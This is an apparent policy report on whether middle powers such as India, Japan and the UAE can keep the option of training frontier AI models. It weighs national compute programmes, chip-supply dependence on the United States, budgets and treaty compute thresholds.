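A frontier model may be worth almost nothing extra for routine work. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In cyber defence, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 that found a wider gap than that lag suggests. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. A defence ministry could therefore value a frontier model much more than an education ministry would.

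The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis argues that it moves in cycles, with a leading developer finding a new method and pulling ahead, then others working out the method and closing the gap. Norland can't know what stage the cycle will be at when it needs the option.

Using the option also takes time. Suppose Norland needed a year to obtain chips, run experiments and train its model. If open-weight models stayed four months behind the frontier throughout, by the end of that year they would be eight months ahead of where the frontier was when Norland started. Norland's model would have to outperform these free alternatives. For most purposes, the option is therefore useful only if developers stop publishing their weights or a government blocks access to them.

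A country that relies on open-weight models could lose access to new ones if developers stop releasing them or governments restrict them. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Alibaba, one of the main open-weight developers, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. In July 2026 the US government was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which prompted protests from American technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep their own copies of the weights, with enough hardware to run them. A foreign government can't switch off a copy that a country already has, but the copy will fall further behind the frontier every month.

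### Who would supply the chips

CNAS's August 2026 update reported that Nvidia supplied chips to 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects in its index. The share was 52% in the original April edition, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Powers 52% Of Sovereign AI Projects* (2026). This decline is weak evidence of growing independence, because some projects disclose no chip supplier, including a Spanish health computing centre and a shared facility at the University of Cape Town. The other named suppliers include AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which are also American.

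CNAS doubts that any government computing project outside China could be wholly independent of American technology in the near term. The US government could therefore interrupt supplies to far more than 45% of the projects. The index contains no data on how often it would do so.

Woodward and Rogoyski list what each programme still depends on, which gives a better idea of where the calculation could fail. The last column of the table applies their findings to the inputs above.

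| Programme | Remaining dependence | Input most affected |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | US chips and export conditions, limits on cooperation with China | Chance of refusal |
| Saudi Arabia | US rules on technology, risk of poor execution | Chance of refusal, cost of keeping the option |
| European Union, including France | Imported chips, expensive energy | Chance of refusal, cost of use |
| India | Foreign capital and chips | Chance of refusal, cost of keeping the option |
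| Japan | Integration into global supply chains | Chance of refusal |

All five programmes depend on foreign suppliers, but the risk that those suppliers will refuse to sell differs. Japan could retaliate by withholding its chipmaking equipment. The UAE has accepted American conditions in return for chips, which may make refusal less likely while it complies and more likely if it starts a project that Washington opposes.

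The chance that suppliers refuse to sell Norland chips also depends on why it wants its own model. If the United States had cut off access to American models, the same dispute might well stop American companies from selling it chips, and a refusal rate of 60% could be too low. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing their weights, American suppliers might be willing to sell. An average refusal rate across all years would hide this difference. The relevant rate is the one for the years when Norland wants to train.

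Norland could buy chips in advance to reduce the risk. Suppose this raised the cost of keeping the option from 5 to 8 and cut the refusal rate from 60% to 10%. The option would then be worth 9, slightly more than it cost. But the chips lose value so quickly that Norland would have to replace them every few years, and a second purchase would cancel the gain.

### Whether smaller models preserve the skill

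Supporters of national model programmes argue that a country can learn on smaller models and scale up later, because much of the work is similar. A team has to clean trillions of words of data, keep thousands of chips working together and recover when some fail. A team that does this every year should be able to manage a larger training run once the government provides the money.

The best evidence for this view comes from Chinese companies with far less compute than their American rivals. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 148 on the capabilities index. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 with about 86 times as much training compute. The example 10,000-chip cluster could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 17 days. South Korea's A.X K1 used about a third as much compute as Kimi K2.5, so a run of this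 size is within reach of a government programme.

This comparison makes Kimi K2.5, the smaller model, look better than it should. The estimate for Grok 4 is rough, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Kimi K2.5 was also not at the frontier when it came out, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 154.

The companies' budgets are also modest by national standards. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, according to Denain and Wu, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. Norland's 5 billion would cover Z.ai's spending for 23 years at that level, but it would run out in the fourth year if the spending tripled annually, as OpenAI's total compute spending does.

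*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site, also gives an optimistic account of the available talent. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as originating from or working in countries other than the United States and China. Because the count includes researchers by origin, it would cover a French or Indian researcher who had worked in California for twenty years. The essay also argues that frontier training is still affordable for a group of mid-sized economies acting together, but may not remain so.

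Sceptics reply that a country without frontier-scale spending only appears to have the option of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways that developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up.

Middle powers could invent better training methods. But testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can hire many of the best researchers. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so a team that works only with small models may misjudge which methods work best for large ones.

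Middle powers could copy what the leaders have done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep improving while a follower trains its model.

They could also train on the outputs of frontier models, often called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It concludes that the three methods narrow a tenfold gap without closing it, but says the evidence is limited. Most national programmes have a much larger gap.

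Distillation is also the method Norland would be most likely to lose. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models, so the Chinese companies may owe some of their efficiency to access to American models. If Norland used its option because it had lost that access, it could distil only open-weight models. A national team that looks capable while it can query Claude might be much less capable in the emergency its government is paying to prepare for.

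A Stanford FSI workshop report found that many national AI programmes lack clear funding and technical expertise. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) describes a related criticism that advocates of AI sovereignty confuse control over objects with capability. A government that can buy a data centre in a single budget still can't buy a team with several years of experience training large models.

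The evidence supports the sceptics' doubts that middle powers can reach the frontier, but also the supporters' claim that they can follow it. The compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. A programme of Z.ai's size could probably preserve that ability if it kept its staff and already controlled its chips, but one that fine-tunes Llama once and then disbands its team could not.

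Deployer-only status would limit a country's ability to follow the frontier only if the compute threshold were low. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would still let Norland train a model with 17 times the training compute of Kimi K2.5, while the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would forbid training even Kimi K2.5.

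## India and Japan: public compute for selected teams

The Indian and Japanese governments both invite domestic AI developers to submit proposals, select some of the teams and cover much of the cost of the chips they use. This can give a country people with experience training models. Whether it also gives the country the chips for a frontier training run depends on who owns the chips and how they are connected.

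### The IndiaAI Mission's budget and chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.14 billion. Financial Express gives the split:

| Component | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563 | 44% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
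| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The whole budget would buy between a quarter and two-fifths of one frontier training cluster at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices. But the government subsidises the rent on chips that private companies bid to supply, and buys few itself. According to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government backgrounder, approved users pay Rs 65 (about $0.72) per chip per hour, nearly a third of the average price worldwide.

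India originally planned to provide at least 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), according to narendramodi.in's *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*. The total reached 34,333 in May 2025, more than 38,000 by that December and more than 45,000 by June 2026. Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, said in February 2026 that India should have roughly 100,000 by the end of the year. That now looks unlikely, since in October the government was still taking bids for the next 10,000.

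Spending has been much slower. India spent Rs 19 crore on the Mission in the year to March 2025. It budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the following year, then cut that to Rs 800 crore, and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the government spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of the five-year budget in three financial years.

Demand is weak too. Financial Express cites a recent report that nearly 80% of the Mission's chips are unused. It also cites the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that few Indian start-ups train models and that large Indian IT companies prefer global cloud services. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), a senior official says there is "not enough uptake" and that suppliers should be able to sell computing time to anyone in the world.

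For the latest 10,000 chips, the government plans to buy five years of computing time from the suppliers and pass it on to users. If it bought every hour at the Mission's average price of Rs 115, the bill would be:

10,000 chips × 43,800 hours × Rs 115 ≈ Rs 5,040 crore

This is more than the Mission's entire compute budget, before subtracting any fees from users. The government could reduce the cost by choosing cheaper chips, but a guarantee on this scale would probably need new money.

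The obvious source would be AI Mission 2.0. In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it would follow in five to six months, with more financial support, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. The $70 billion in that headline is about 60 times the Mission's budget, so it can't be the government's spending on the programme. In February Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 chips under Mission 2.0 and said India would order them within a week, according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA для ускорения развития ИИ*. But in November officials were still describing their work as part of the original Rs 10,372 crore Mission, and there is no known budget for a successor.

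### How India chooses its teams

By the end of April 2025 the Mission had received 506 proposals for foundation models, which are general models that developers can adapt to many uses. The Ministry of Electronics & IT says it selected teams through several stages of expert evaluation. The ministry's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists the first four: Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Eight more followed, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

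The Mission divided its money unevenly. BharatGen's award of Rs 988.6 crore (about $109 million), reported in Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders*, is half of the Mission's budget for models. The award is meant to pay for a model of up to a trillion parameters, but BharatGen has less for the whole project than MiniMax spent on research and development compute in one year. Sarvam received about Rs 247 crore in support, according to PIB, and Fractal Analytics received Rs 35 crore for a reasoning model.

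The teams keep the intellectual property in their models, according to a government reply to parliament reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). This may attract better applicants, but it also means that India could pay to train a team that a foreign company then buys, as happened to Britain with DeepMind.

Singh and Sengupta's model of sovereignty suggests another weakness. They find that India has footholds in data, compute and local norms but weaker control over models. In their formula, a country's score for model control includes the term θ × D × C, where D is its data score, C its compute score and θ the strength of the link between them. If D is 0.2 and C is 0.6, raising C to 0.8 would add 0.04θ to the model score, while raising D to 0.4 would add 0.12θ. The Mission has budgeted 23 times as much for compute as for datasets. Chips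 cost far more than text, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the split is wrong, but the formula would lead one to expect idle chips if data were the scarcer input.

### The models so far

Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam says the larger one uses about 10 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute then gives about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third of the figure for South Korea's A.X K1.

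Soket released EKA-1 in November 2026, with 26 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens of training data. If it uses all its parameters for every token, its training compute was:

6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations

The example cluster of 10,000 chips could have done this in about three and a half days. EKA-1 is also much smaller than the 120-billion-parameter model Soket was selected to build. A smaller model trained on more text can be better, so the change isn't necessarily a failure, but it suggests caution about plans that the government and its teams describe by parameter count.

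BharatGen launched Param-2 in February 2026. The model has 17 billion parameters and covers India's 22 officially recognised languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Even if it used them all, it would have needed about 20 trillion tokens to match the training compute of A.X K1. According to NDTV's *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future*, BharatGen had first trained a model of 2.9 billion parameters in Hindi and English, then one of 7 billion in 16 languages. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads the project, said the first model was for building the team's own capability.

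Chariot-1, launched on 26 November 2026, includes a language model and a speech model, both trained from scratch in India. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) gives no parameter or token count. Chariot-1's developers report a method for representing 12 Indian scripts with one shared alphabet. They say it needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, and improved performance in Indian languages by 5–8% for the same compute. If independent tests confirm this, the method would be an example of a skill that a programme of small models can produce and a foreign supplier can't withdraw.

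An unnamed official told Business Standard that some domestic models had achieved up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a test, so the claim is hard to assess. A model could score 80% as high as a frontier model on Hindi questions and still fail nearly all of the difficult software tasks that the frontier model completes.

### Sarvam's trillion-parameter plan

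Sarvam announced in July 2026 that it would train a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months. It plans to use 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and to focus on coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific reasoning, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months*. Its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said one reason for India to build its own models is that Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights.

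A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. It would take about 21 months to match Grok 4's training run and about a week to match Moonshot's run for Kimi K2.5. If Sarvam gets its chips on time, it will have enough compute to train a model similar to those of the smaller Chinese developers. Its team would still have to show that it can run a cluster of this size and find training methods as efficient as Moonshot's.

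The parameter count is a poor guide to how close the model would be to the frontier. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. With 100 billion parameters at a time and 30 trillion tokens, training would take 1.8 × 10^25. Sarvam's cluster could train either model, and the second would still need less than 4% as much compute as Grok 4 did.

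### The supercomputer financed from the UAE

India will also host a machine that it isn't paying for. In February 2026 G42, the Emirati company behind the planned Abu Dhabi campus, agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chip company Cerebras. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. The parties formalised the deal in May, during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, writes that the UAE provides the capital, American companies provide the chips, and Indian rules govern the data, which must stay in India.

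If the 8 exaflops are measured the same way as an H100's speed, the machine is about as fast as 8,000 H100s. It could then perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, somewhat more than GPT-4's training took. Manufacturers often quote speeds for less precise arithmetic or favourable conditions, so its real capacity for training may be lower.

Joshi treats the deal as an example of managed interdependence, in which a country accepts foreign suppliers but sets the terms. That seems fair for data, since India's rules can stop a foreign company from moving Indian records abroad. The terms are less favourable for the option to develop a frontier model, because India can't use those rules to make anyone deliver or repair a computer. Until the machine is installed, a decision in either Washington or Abu Dhabi could end the project.

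### What 45,000 chips could train

If all of the Mission's 45,000 chips were H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, they could perform:

45,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

This is more than seven times the training compute of Mistral Large 2, and the same cluster could match Grok 4's in about 320 days. By this calculation, India would be close to having a real option, but there are three reasons to reject that result.

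The chips vary widely. The ministry's price list from May 2025 runs from Nvidia's L4, a small chip with about an eighth of the H100's speed, to the B200, a Blackwell chip. It also includes AMD and Intel chips and Amazon's Inferentia, which is designed for running models. In the first bidding round, 12,896 of the 18,693 chips were H100s and another 1,480 were H200s, which have more memory but about the same peak speed. Some of the others are faster than an H100, so mixing types doesn't always reduce total speed. But it makes a single training run much harder, because software tuned for one maker's chips needs work before it runs well on another's, and the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest.

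The chips are also spread across 14 or 15 companies, with an average of about 3,000 each. During training, chips must constantly exchange their results, which they do over very fast links inside a data centre. Sarvam announced that its 10,000 Blackwells would be India's largest deployment of compute. If so, no provider had a more powerful cluster at the time. Researchers are working on training across distant sites, but a government that had to rely on it would add a technical risk to an already difficult project.

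By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute from the same pool of chips. Of the 190 approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and other small companies, and the rest to researchers and students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Most projects would have to stop work if the government used the whole pool for one model.

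The table shows how much the answer changes with the set of chips. The calculations use H100 speeds for all chips except those in Sarvam's cluster, and again assume 40% of peak speed.

| Chips | Number | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Mission, as one cluster | 45,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Sarvam's planned Blackwell cluster | 10,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| All H100s and H200s from the first round | 14,376 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
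| UAE-financed supercomputer | about 8,000 equivalent | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| One average provider | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Government system in Delhi | about 1,100 equivalent | 3.8 × 10^24 |

The last row is a 1.1-exaflop system that the government has ordered for its own data centre. It is the smallest entry in the table but the one the government would control most directly. It could repeat the A.X K1 training run in about two months.

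Actual use is lower still, since the government has approved 9.3 million chip-hours for the 237 projects, enough to run 45,000 chips for less than nine days. The total may leave out compute that the model teams receive separately, because the 5,000 chips BharatGen has used would use up all 9.3 million chip-hours in 78 days.

Unused chips could in theory help India, because the government could reassign them without interrupting anyone. Letting providers sell the unused time abroad would make reassignment harder. A provider with a two-year contract to serve a customer in Singapore can't hand its chips to Sarvam at a month's notice unless the contract or a new law allows it. The plan to buy five years of time on 10,000 chips would help more, provided the chips were fast and in one place, and the government had the right to assign them all to a single team.

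### Indian officials on frontier models

At the launch of Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters, in June 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that the country "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature" (The Pioneer, *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026). He was answering people who doubted that anyone could build models in India at all, and did not promise that Indian models would match the best American ones.

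Three months later, ministry sources came close to ruling that out as a goal. Journalists had asked whether India would slow its AI work after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned about frontier models. The sources replied, "We are not at the frontier end of it", and said that India's intention from the beginning was to build applications and models that work for its people, not necessarily frontier models (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)).

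The case for applications is strong in India. The government argues in its backgrounder that AI creates value only when it reaches people at scale, citing tools that help farmers with pests and irrigation or translate public services. A farmer who needs advice in Odia gains more from a cheap model that understands the question than from an expensive one that is better at advanced mathematics. Ramakrishnan adds that serving 1.4 billion people from central data centres would use too much energy, so he wants small models that institutions can run locally. A government that accepted these arguments could spend its next Rs 1,000 crore on deployment and lose little by giving up frontier training.

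But the government worries about depending on foreign models. In October Krishnan warned that companies could train their models on Indian users' data, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. He called for a "judicious mix" of measures to preserve strategic autonomy, including open-weight models that Indian institutions can run without sending data abroad. In November officials said they might tell critical government departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Such a rule would require good domestic models for defence, though not necessarily frontier ones.

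These positions are consistent if India wants to be able to build useful models but has no current plan to lead. They don't show that it would accept a legal ban on frontier training. The ministry sources cited India's distance from the frontier as a reason not to pause Indian research, which is an argument against restriction. India also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government can decline to build something while refusing to promise that it never will.

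### What suppliers could take from India

India has a firm hold on its trained people, its language data and the weights of its finished models. Chips that Indian companies own and have installed are also fairly secure. A supplier could make the chips less useful over time by withholding spare parts and software updates, but it couldn't easily switch them off unless they had the kind of remote controls Belfield discusses.

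India's weak point is getting the next generation of chips. The IT ministry has said that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". India has approved 12 semiconductor projects, but its largest planned chip factory, run by Tata Electronics, will make chips at 28 to 110 nanometres. These numbers label generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and Nvidia's H100 belongs to the 4-nanometre generation. Tata's chips can go into cars and appliances, but they can't replace the ones Sarvam needs.

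Some of India's training is also done on hardware rented from foreign companies. ZenteiQ, another selected team, trained its Dhīr models on Google Cloud. That access could end long before an Indian provider's installed chips would wear out.

The risk that American companies will refuse to sell AI chips to India seems modest for now. India and the United States agreed in 2026 to expand trade in AI chips and other technology, and India has joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. Those ties give American companies a reason to keep selling. They would protect India less if it wanted the chips for a project the US government opposed, which is the situation a deployer-only treaty would create.

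India is therefore best placed to train a model a year or more behind the frontier. Several Indian teams have trained small models, and Sarvam's cluster could provide enough compute for a much larger one. To train a frontier model, India would need many more chips in one place, a budget far above the Mission's, and continued American permission to buy chips.

### Japan's GENIAC programme and ABCI machines

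Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024. The ministry and its funding agency, NEDO, choose developers through open competitions and pay much of their computing costs, usually for about six months. They also arrange meetings where teams share methods and find companies willing to supply data or try the models. The first three rounds supported 10, 20 and 24 projects, with the third group chosen in July 2025.

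The short rounds resemble India's competitions but leave less room for a single large project. They give many teams practice, and the ministry can drop a weak team after half a year. A team that does well has to apply again or find its own money to train a larger model.

GENIAC has produced models trained with about as much compute as India's. Preferred Elements, part of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, trained PLaMo-100B from scratch with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That equals the estimate for EKA-1, although the Japanese team finished about two years earlier. Japan's National Institute of Informatics, with partial support from GENIAC, trained a model with 172 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Both runs exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Other GENIAC teams adapted open-weight models,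 including Meta's Llama, so the number of projects overstates how many Japanese teams can train a large model from scratch.

Much of the compute came from American cloud companies. Amazon Web Services said it supported 12 teams in the second round with 127 servers of eight H100s each, or about 1,000 chips. A Japanese team that rents these chips keeps the experience it gains, but the American company owns the hardware and could end the service under a US export order.

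The ABCI machines give Japan more control. ABCI, the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, belongs to AIST, a national research institute, which opened the first version to researchers and companies in 2018. The third version has run since January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Under the assumptions used for India:

6,128 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

ABCI could therefore repeat the estimated training run of GPT-4 or Mistral Large 2 in 100 days, if other users gave up their time. It has less than a seventh as many chips as the IndiaAI Mission. But its chips are all the same type, connected in one machine with one public owner, so Japan could redirect them to a national project much more easily than India could. ABCI would still need more than six years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and by then its chips would be obsolete.

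### Japan's plan for a domestic developer

Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to give about one trillion yen over five years to a new company that would develop a domestic AI model. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were expected to supply many of its engineers. The reported target was a model with about a trillion parameters that other Japanese companies could adapt, especially for robots. The economy ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 included about 390 billion yen for domestic models, data, and AI for robots and other machines.

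At the exchange rate of the time, one trillion yen was about $6.4 billion, more than five times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. It would average about $1.3 billion a year. That is about six times what Z.ai spent on research and development compute in a year, so a capable company with this money should be able to follow the frontier. But it is slightly less than the estimated cost of one frontier training run in 2026, not counting experiments, so the company could not stay at the frontier with public money alone. Private investment could add to the total, and SoftBank has its own plans for large data centres.

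Japan's official strategy doesn't require it to match the best American models. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It acknowledges that Japan has fallen behind other countries in AI use and investment. Its emphasis on trustworthy AI and robotics favours fields where Japanese manufacturers have data and customers that foreign developers lack. A model that controls factory robots well could be valuable to Japan even if its general ability were a year behind that of the best American model.

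A deployer-only treaty with a low compute threshold could still block that plan. Training a trillion-parameter model on ABCI for 100 days would use about 20 times the compute the MIRI limit allows, but less than 10^26 operations. Japan could probably accept a limit of 10^26 for several years.

Japan depends on Nvidia for ABCI's successor and for most of the new company's chips, so the US government could still prevent it from expanding. Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker in Hokkaido, aims to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027 but has not yet shown that it can. Japan would also need competitive AI chip designs. Japan's position is still stronger than India's, mainly because it could retaliate by withholding its chipmaking equipment.

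## The UAE, Saudi Arabia and France: large data centres and national AI developers

While India and Japan divide public compute among dozens of teams, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and France rely more on very large data centres and on one or two domestic developers each. A single site of the planned size could hold enough chips for a frontier training run, and no machine in the Indian or Japanese programmes is large enough for one. But American companies would operate much of the capacity in the Gulf and decide which models to train there.

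### The Falcon and K2 models

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, began releasing its Falcon models in 2023. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, describe versions with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 3.5 trillion tokens, the longest openly documented training run at the time. By their own assessment, which covered models before the final training that turns them into useful assistants, it was among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large.

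The paper confirms reports that the institute trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud. The team used up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. It reports the compute as 43,500 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day:

43,500 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

The formula based on parameters and tokens gives the same result. Amazon's links between chips were slow for such a large run, so the team wrote its own software to divide the work among the chips. The UAE therefore gained experience of large-scale training without owning the hardware. It lost some of that experience when Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, who co-wrote the paper, left to found Adaptive ML, a company based in Paris and New York.

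Later Falcon models were smaller, but the institute trained them on more text. The table includes K2-V2, a model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
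| Falcon3-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |

Training Falcon-H1-34B took about as much compute as training Falcon-180B had two years earlier. The gap with frontier models widened in that time, as GPT-4 had used about six times as much training compute as Falcon-180B, while Grok 4 used about 135 times as much as Falcon-H1-34B. The institute stopped competing on scale, perhaps for good reasons, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

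The institute has also concentrated on Arabic. Bilal Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm, writes for the Atlantic Council that Arabic has more than 400 million native speakers but makes up only about 0.6% of the training data in leading models. The institute trained Falcon Arabic, released in 2025, on text originally written in Arabic. In January 2026 it released Falcon-H1 Arabic, in sizes up to 34 billion parameters. A country with deployer-only status could continue this work, provided the compute threshold was not as low as the MIRI draft's.

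The university made a different kind of progress with *K2-Think* (2025), which started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It improved the model's reasoning with further training and by having it generate several answers and select the best. *K2-Think* reports matching or beating the leading open models on difficult mathematics. But Alibaba had already done the most compute-intensive part, training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for the 32-billion-parameter version.

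The university trained K2-V2 from scratch, so it no longer needed a Chinese base model. After a simple round of fine-tuning, K2-V2 performed about as well as larger models such as DeepSeek V3.1 in the developers' own tests, reported in *K2-V2* (2025). It scored 62.1 on Arena Hard V2, a test of conversation, roughly level with an Alibaba model that has more than three times as many parameters. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, about four months before K2-V2. If independent tests support these results, the university is fairly close behind the better open-weight developers. K2-V2 took nearly as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But some of the university's model developers work at its Silicon Valley laboratory, so the UAE may not be able to count on all of them in a dispute with Washington.

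### Stargate UAE

The UAE's largest data centre project is much bigger than anything its own developers have used. In May 2025, the UAE and US governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 is developing the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the whole campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

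Only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE have a completion date. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that G42 gave only 2026 as the target and confirmed no dates for the rest of Stargate UAE or the wider campus. At the end of October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first phase as expected that year. There is no known announcement that any of the project is operating.

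Cost estimates also vary. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put Stargate UAE alone at $30 billion. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) gave more than $30 billion for the entire campus. Reuters' figure is more plausible, because at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the five-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion.

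The first phase would be large enough for frontier training. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, its 200 megawatts could run about 110,000 to 150,000 chips. If these were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly 95 to 130 days, and newer chips would take less time. By this measure, the UAE would be better placed than India or Japan to develop a frontier model.

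But the UAE would not control the cluster. G42 is paying for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. A G42 executive said the company was discussing the campus's other four gigawatts with large American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

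The uses announced so far are mostly inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE. Abu Dhabi's food safety authority is already using such chips to test a system that helps officials check food imports against regulations, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has also presented AI services as a possible export. A country with deployer-only status could do all of this.

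Running a model on local chips helps a government keep its data in the country, but it doesn't guarantee continued service. Baloch points out that a government with legal authority over the company that owns a model has authority over the model wherever it runs. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop serving Emirati users, OpenAI could disable its models in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, warns that a supplier could also slow a model's responses or substitute an older version, and the customer might be unable to prove that this was deliberate.

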